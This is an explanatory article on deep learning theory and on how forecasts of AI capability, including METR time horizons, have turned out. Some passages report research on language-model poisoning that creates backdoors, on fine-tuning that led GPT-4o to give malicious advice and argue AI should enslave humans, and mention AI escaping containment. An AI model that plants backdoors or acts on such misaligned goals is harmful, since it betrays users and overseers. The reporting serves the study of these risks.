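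Developers also use gradient descent, which moves from one setting to the next and may never get near the favoured solution. When Chen and colleagues trained their small network with stochastic gradient descent, it tended to move from solutions with high loss and low estimated λ to solutions with lower loss and higher λ, which roughly fits the theory. But they never saw it switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. Levine calls the link between the theory and gradient descent a central open question.

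Sudden switches also make it hard to tell whether something has gone wrong with the learning process, as *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) points out.

### What the data teach by accident

Training data can affect a model in ways that nobody intended. Levine gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent kept moving right instead of going to the coin.

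The question-forming experiment had a less obvious ambiguity. The example questions never showed which rule was correct, but other sentences in the data, which had a clause in the middle, made training more likely to find the correct one. When the share of these sentences reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Researchers whom the team surveyed had not foreseen the result.

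Adding harmless data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data, meaning examples planted to cause bad behaviour. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had little effect on small models alone, but created a backdoor once the researchers added harmless data that contrasted with it. A backdoor is bad behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. This may be because the contrast makes the trigger the easiest way to tell the two kinds of example apart.

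These results make it risky to judge a dataset one example at a time. The same example can push training towards different programs depending on what else is in the data, and developers cannot test every combination.

### Abilities that people find later

Even if we could predict a model's weights perfectly, we still wouldn't know what people will be able to do with it. For example, Zeng and colleagues greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 just by having it write and check programs. Someone may invent a prompt or tool like this long after developers have finished testing a model.

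Further training can also bring out abilities that a test missed. In the experiment with MMLU questions, the copies that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so their scores were a poor measure of their knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also cite Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that some abilities appear in smaller models after fine-tuning on the task. The smaller models may have been large enough to learn these abilities but trained on too few examples of them.

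Developers can therefore fine-tune a model on a worrying task before release to see how close it is to succeeding. If a few examples are enough, the model probably had most of the ability already, but if it needs long training, it may have learned something new. This test cannot show what the model could do with tools that do not exist yet.

### What a theory would have to deliver

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory is already emerging and compares it to physics. The theory would predict, from first principles, important statistics of training, the final weights and performance. That is a realistic aim for averages such as the loss.

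To predict a new ability, a theory would have to identify, without training a network, the programs that could fit the data. Because the random seed can affect which program training finds, the theory would also have to give the probability that gradient descent reaches each one. It would then have to predict how well each program would do on real tasks, with whatever prompts and tools people will use.

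Theorists can already predict what training finds in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Levine describes a solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for networks that start from small, suitably arranged weights. The network learns the patterns that link inputs to outputs one at a time, strongest first. If s is the strength of a pattern and a is how much of it the network has learned, then

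rate of change of a ∝ a × (s − a)

Learning is slow at first, speeds up and then levels off as a approaches s. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. Theorists can forecast these sudden improvements only because they can calculate every pattern from the data before training starts. Nobody can list in advance the programs that a language model might learn.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet wrote in *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (2018) that there was a good theory of programs but not yet one of how to find them, partly because nobody had a proper theory of "spaces" of programs. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) takes a step toward one by connecting the internal structure of a Turing machine to its learning coefficient, λ. If two machines fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning tends to favor the one with the lower λ. But this result is about Bayesian learning,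 and it compares programs that somebody has already written down.

Levine proposes a much smaller test for a theory, based on the coin game. The game is played on a line, with the coin at the right-hand end except in a chosen fraction of training episodes, when its position is random. The theory must predict the probability that the trained network will move right even when the coin is on its left. Mathematicians can answer this for linear networks, where the result depends on how the game is presented to the network. For ordinary networks the problem is unsolved, even with two hidden units and a coin that never moves during training.

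## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Without a theory that predicts AI capabilities, people forecast them from experience or by extending a trend. Some of these forecasts were specific enough to check. Since 2021, forecasts of test scores have been too low more often than too high, with large errors in both directions.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have on four tests by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table compares their first-year forecasts with the results, which Steinhardt (2022) discussed in *AI forecasting one year in*.

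| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool a network) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt had thought was too optimistic. They gave a probability for every possible score, and had considered the actual results on MATH and MMLU extremely unlikely.

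Hypermind's website limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

Extending the trend in model size would not have produced a better forecast. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and said that real progress would likely require better algorithms. This was partly right, because Google's record-setting model used a chain of thought and the early models did not. One commenter on Steinhardt's article suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new tests. On Lambada, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

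Google published its result on the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the forecasters would have seemed much more accurate, so the accuracy of a forecast for a particular date depends partly on when companies release their models.

### The olympiad and the open problems

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and on a reading test.

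The superforecasters and experts were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which simple rules predict well, so this result may not carry over to AI.

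Few people seem to have recorded probabilities for AI solving famous open problems. In September 2026, Aaronson recalled what he and other computer scientists had said twenty years earlier. Most of them regarded an AI takeover in their lifetimes as a fantasy, and thought it especially implausible that a superintelligence would appear without warning. They said that people would first see AI agents escaping from containment and AI solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the Millennium Problems, which carry prizes of $1 million each, and that this would be the time to panic. By the time Aaronson wrote this, an OpenAI model had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems.

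Aaronson concluded that he had been wrong about how important AI would become in his lifetime, but he and his colleagues were right that there would be warning signs. His account is a recollection with no dates or probabilities, so it is weaker evidence than the tournament.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at the evaluation organisation METR, predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided she was wrong, although she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

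### Forecasts that were too high

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Carlini, who quotes the prediction, notes that researchers later put their hopes in hand-written rules, which also failed to produce such a machine. Language models can now do the tasks that involve only words, about fifty years later than Minsky predicted.

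GPT-4.5 disappointed people who expected a much larger model to be much better. OpenAI released it in early 2025 and wrote that it was not a frontier model. Carlini thought that from then on, ten times the money might buy only a slightly better model. That would also have been a poor forecast, because reinforcement learning was already producing faster gains. A few months earlier, just before the first reasoning models appeared, people had been saying that there would be nothing much better than GPT-4.

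Expectations for self-driving cars were also too high. In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Skalse guesses that a few years before 2023, most people would have expected self-driving cars to be much easier to build than a system that writes creative fiction. Language models were writing stories by 2023, but in October 2026 LeCun said that nobody had yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

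### Which tasks are hard, and which depend on others

Skalse argues that people make two mistakes about AI, one of which is misjudging which tasks are harder than others, as they did with driving cars and writing fiction. Similarly, early researchers thought that seeing and moving would be easier for machines than planning and reasoning.

People also misjudge which abilities depend on which others. Chess programs surpassed every human by searching through enormous numbers of moves, though many had thought this would require planning with abstract ideas such as controlling the centre of the board. GPT-3 could later play decent chess, but it could not find its way through a small maze described in words or reverse a long word.

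In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than chance at choosing between pairs of research proposals. Someone who made the second mistake in 2021 might have expected any system that could prove famous conjectures to be a good judge of research ideas. Aaronson also mentions that AI still doesn't unload his dishwasher.

This makes it hard to use one achievement as a sign that another is near. A forecaster can correctly predict when AI will reach a milestone and still be wrong about what else it will be able to do by then.

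Claims about what AI can't do have often proved wrong for similar reasons. Until about 2021, Carlini regarded language models as toys with no practical use, and was fairly certain that learning to predict the next token would not lead a model to build an internal picture of the world. He was wrong about both. He later listed four possible limits, and models have since passed all of them, at least in part. Mazes are no longer a good example of a limit either, since GPT-6 Astra wrote its own navigation program for a maze game.

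By autumn 2026, AI systems had still not passed other proposed limits, including the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage and LeCun's example of learning to drive in a few hours.

### A year of better forecasts

People did better at predicting test scores in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

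| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
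| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, so that forecast was easier than it looks. Some people who underestimated Cybench scores had assumed the test would be hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse than most forecasts of test scores.

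People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate at predicting the next year's scores. Their accuracy therefore did not show whose view of the more distant future was right.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the time horizons of models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An AI usually takes much less time.

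METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is 1/2. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.8. The formula then gives it roughly a one in four chance on an eight-hour task.

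METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that a model can do a day's work in any profession, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results. The people who did the tasks also knew only as much about the project as a new employee would.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023.

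Some people had expected even faster growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development, included a curve that reached about four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. Forum users pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes.

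### Whether the 2026 models followed the trend

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who had come third in the survey of 421 people, calculated that the long-run trend would bring this to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. But in February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) then raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

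Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a five-hour horizon would have grown to about seven and a half hours in that time. The new model was well above even this faster trend by METR's best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been on the trend. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

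In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at work that required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

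The trend may also look smoother than the underlying progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

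The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Such an error hardly affects the doubling time because it multiplies every horizon by about the same amount. If the true horizons of two models are 10 and 20 hours instead of 5 and 10, the second is still twice the first.

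We can't tell from the doubling time, however reliable it is, whether growth has a ceiling. METR has seen no sign that growth is slowing, but a curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential early on. METR points out that if we fitted such a curve to the data so far, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Trends inside the companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such trends with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. He estimated METR horizons for the companies' models from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. His figures imply that OpenAI's models could reliably do real tasks that take a person only about 12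 minutes.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the METR trend to predict when AI will replace researchers. It does not show that METR measured its tasks incorrectly, since METR had warned that real work is messier. Naam also relied on estimated horizons and had little data from Anthropic.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. Google DeepMind tracks its models with an internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate, except that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed the higher score to more compute and to organisational investment.

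That may be correct, but Google gave the explanation after it knew the score. Someone who had only extended the line would have underestimated Argon's score, and outsiders cannot check whether the extra compute was enough to predict the actual result. The News International reported in November that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

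Progress at Anthropic appears to have sped up. METR studied the company with access to confidential information and concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz considers this progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast in August 2025.

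Outsiders cannot judge the evidence well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A single change in the rate of progress is also very little evidence that the rate will keep rising. If the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

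### Smooth averages and surprising details

Like an average score, METR's time horizon is easier to predict than results on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nobody could have predicted which tasks would fall into each group from its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes alone.

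Even the horizon becomes hard to predict over longer periods. It grows about 48-fold in three years if it doubles every 196.5 days, but about 330-fold if it doubles every 130.8 days. METR calculated both rates from the same set of models, changing only the year in which the trend starts.

Skalse takes the poor record of past predictions as a reason to be less confident about all forecasts of AI, and this is right because the errors went both ways. After the 2021 contest, one reader argued that human-level AI would probably also arrive sooner than people expected. But an earlier analysis of predictions on the website Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters there overestimated progress. Surprising failures are also easier to remember than forecasts that were roughly right, such as the one for FrontierMath.

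In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.
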